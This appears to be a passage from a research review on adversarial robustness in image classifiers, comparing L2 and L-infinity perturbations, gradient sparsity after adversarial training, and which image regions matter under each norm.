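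The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and its training objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular loss functions. Experiments cover some of what the proof leaves out. They used the Hoyer measure, which is higher when gradients are sparser, meaning here that most entries are close to zero, though very few are exactly zero. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the measure rose with the L-infinity training budget. When Lunk and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 against L2 attacks instead, the measure fell slightly but stayed about the same.

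### What sparse gradients imply for the two norms

Sparser gradients should make L2 and L-infinity perturbations look less alike, though this is an inference from the linear model rather than a measured result. In that model, the cosine between the two perturbations is approximately 1 minus the Hoyer measure of the gradient. Lunk and colleagues found that this measure was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after L-infinity training in a two-layer network that distinguished frogs from ships. For a gradient with 3,072 values, the cosine would therefore fall from 0.88 to 0.80. Araujo and colleagues found very peaked L2 perturbations after L-infinity training, which fits the same explanation.

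The two norms could come to agree more or less about which regions matter. In the simplest models, a penalty on absolute weights reduces the size of every weight by the same amount, stopping at zero. The table shows the effect of a reduction of 2 on two hypothetical images, each with two regions. The sum of squared weights in a region determines its L2 importance, and the sum of absolute weights determines its L-infinity importance.

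| Picture and region | Weights before | Weights after | Squared sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, object | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 80 → 32 | 16 → 8 |
| First picture, background | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 16 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Second picture, sharp detail | 7, 2, 2, 2 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 61 → 25 | 13 → 5 |
| Second picture, even texture | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 64 → 16 | 16 → 8 |

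In the first picture, the object starts with 83% of the squared sum and 67% of the absolute sum. It ends with 100% of both, so the two norms then agree completely. In the second picture, the texture initially matters more than the detail under both norms. After the shrinkage, the detail matters more under L2, but the texture still matters more under L-infinity.

The foreground results suggest that the first picture better describes the contrast between object and background. If L-infinity training removes most of the background gradient, neither attack gains much by changing the background. Within the object, the ranking of regions may become less stable, because a few sharp details matter more under L2. A comparison on robust classifiers might therefore find that the two norms give more similar results for the object as a whole but less similar results for its parts.

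A higher similarity score for robust classifiers would need careful interpretation. If these classifiers concentrate importance on the object, which is usually in the middle of the image, the similarity expected by chance would rise along with the score. Fooling robust classifiers also takes perturbations several times larger than fooling ordinary ones does, which makes the linear model less reliable and pushes more pixel values to the limits of black or white.

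L2 training doesn't make gradients sparse, so the agreement may also depend on the norm used in training. Such a comparison should separate robust classifiers by training norm.

### The missing comparisons

Among these researchers, only Wang and colleagues compared L2 and L-infinity importance maps from masked attacks, so direct evidence is missing for transformers and adversarially trained classifiers. McNeal and Ratan Murty attacked both kinds of network under both norms but measured the total change in the response. Shirian and Vadaei varied the location of the perturbation on robust transformers, but under a mixed limit. It is still reasonable to expect the same image regions to matter under both norms for these classifiers.

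Transformers in particular could behave differently because they relate all parts of an image to each other. A region is therefore more likely to be useful in combination with some regions and nearly useless with others, which is when the ranking rule for Shapley values fails.

The grid may also need to change, because many vision transformers begin by cutting the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, the 8-by-8 grid from the 2021 comparison has regions 28 pixels wide, so its lines cut through many of these squares, and barring the attack from one region would leave parts of them open to it. A 7-by-7 grid avoids this because each region is 32 pixels wide and holds exactly four squares.
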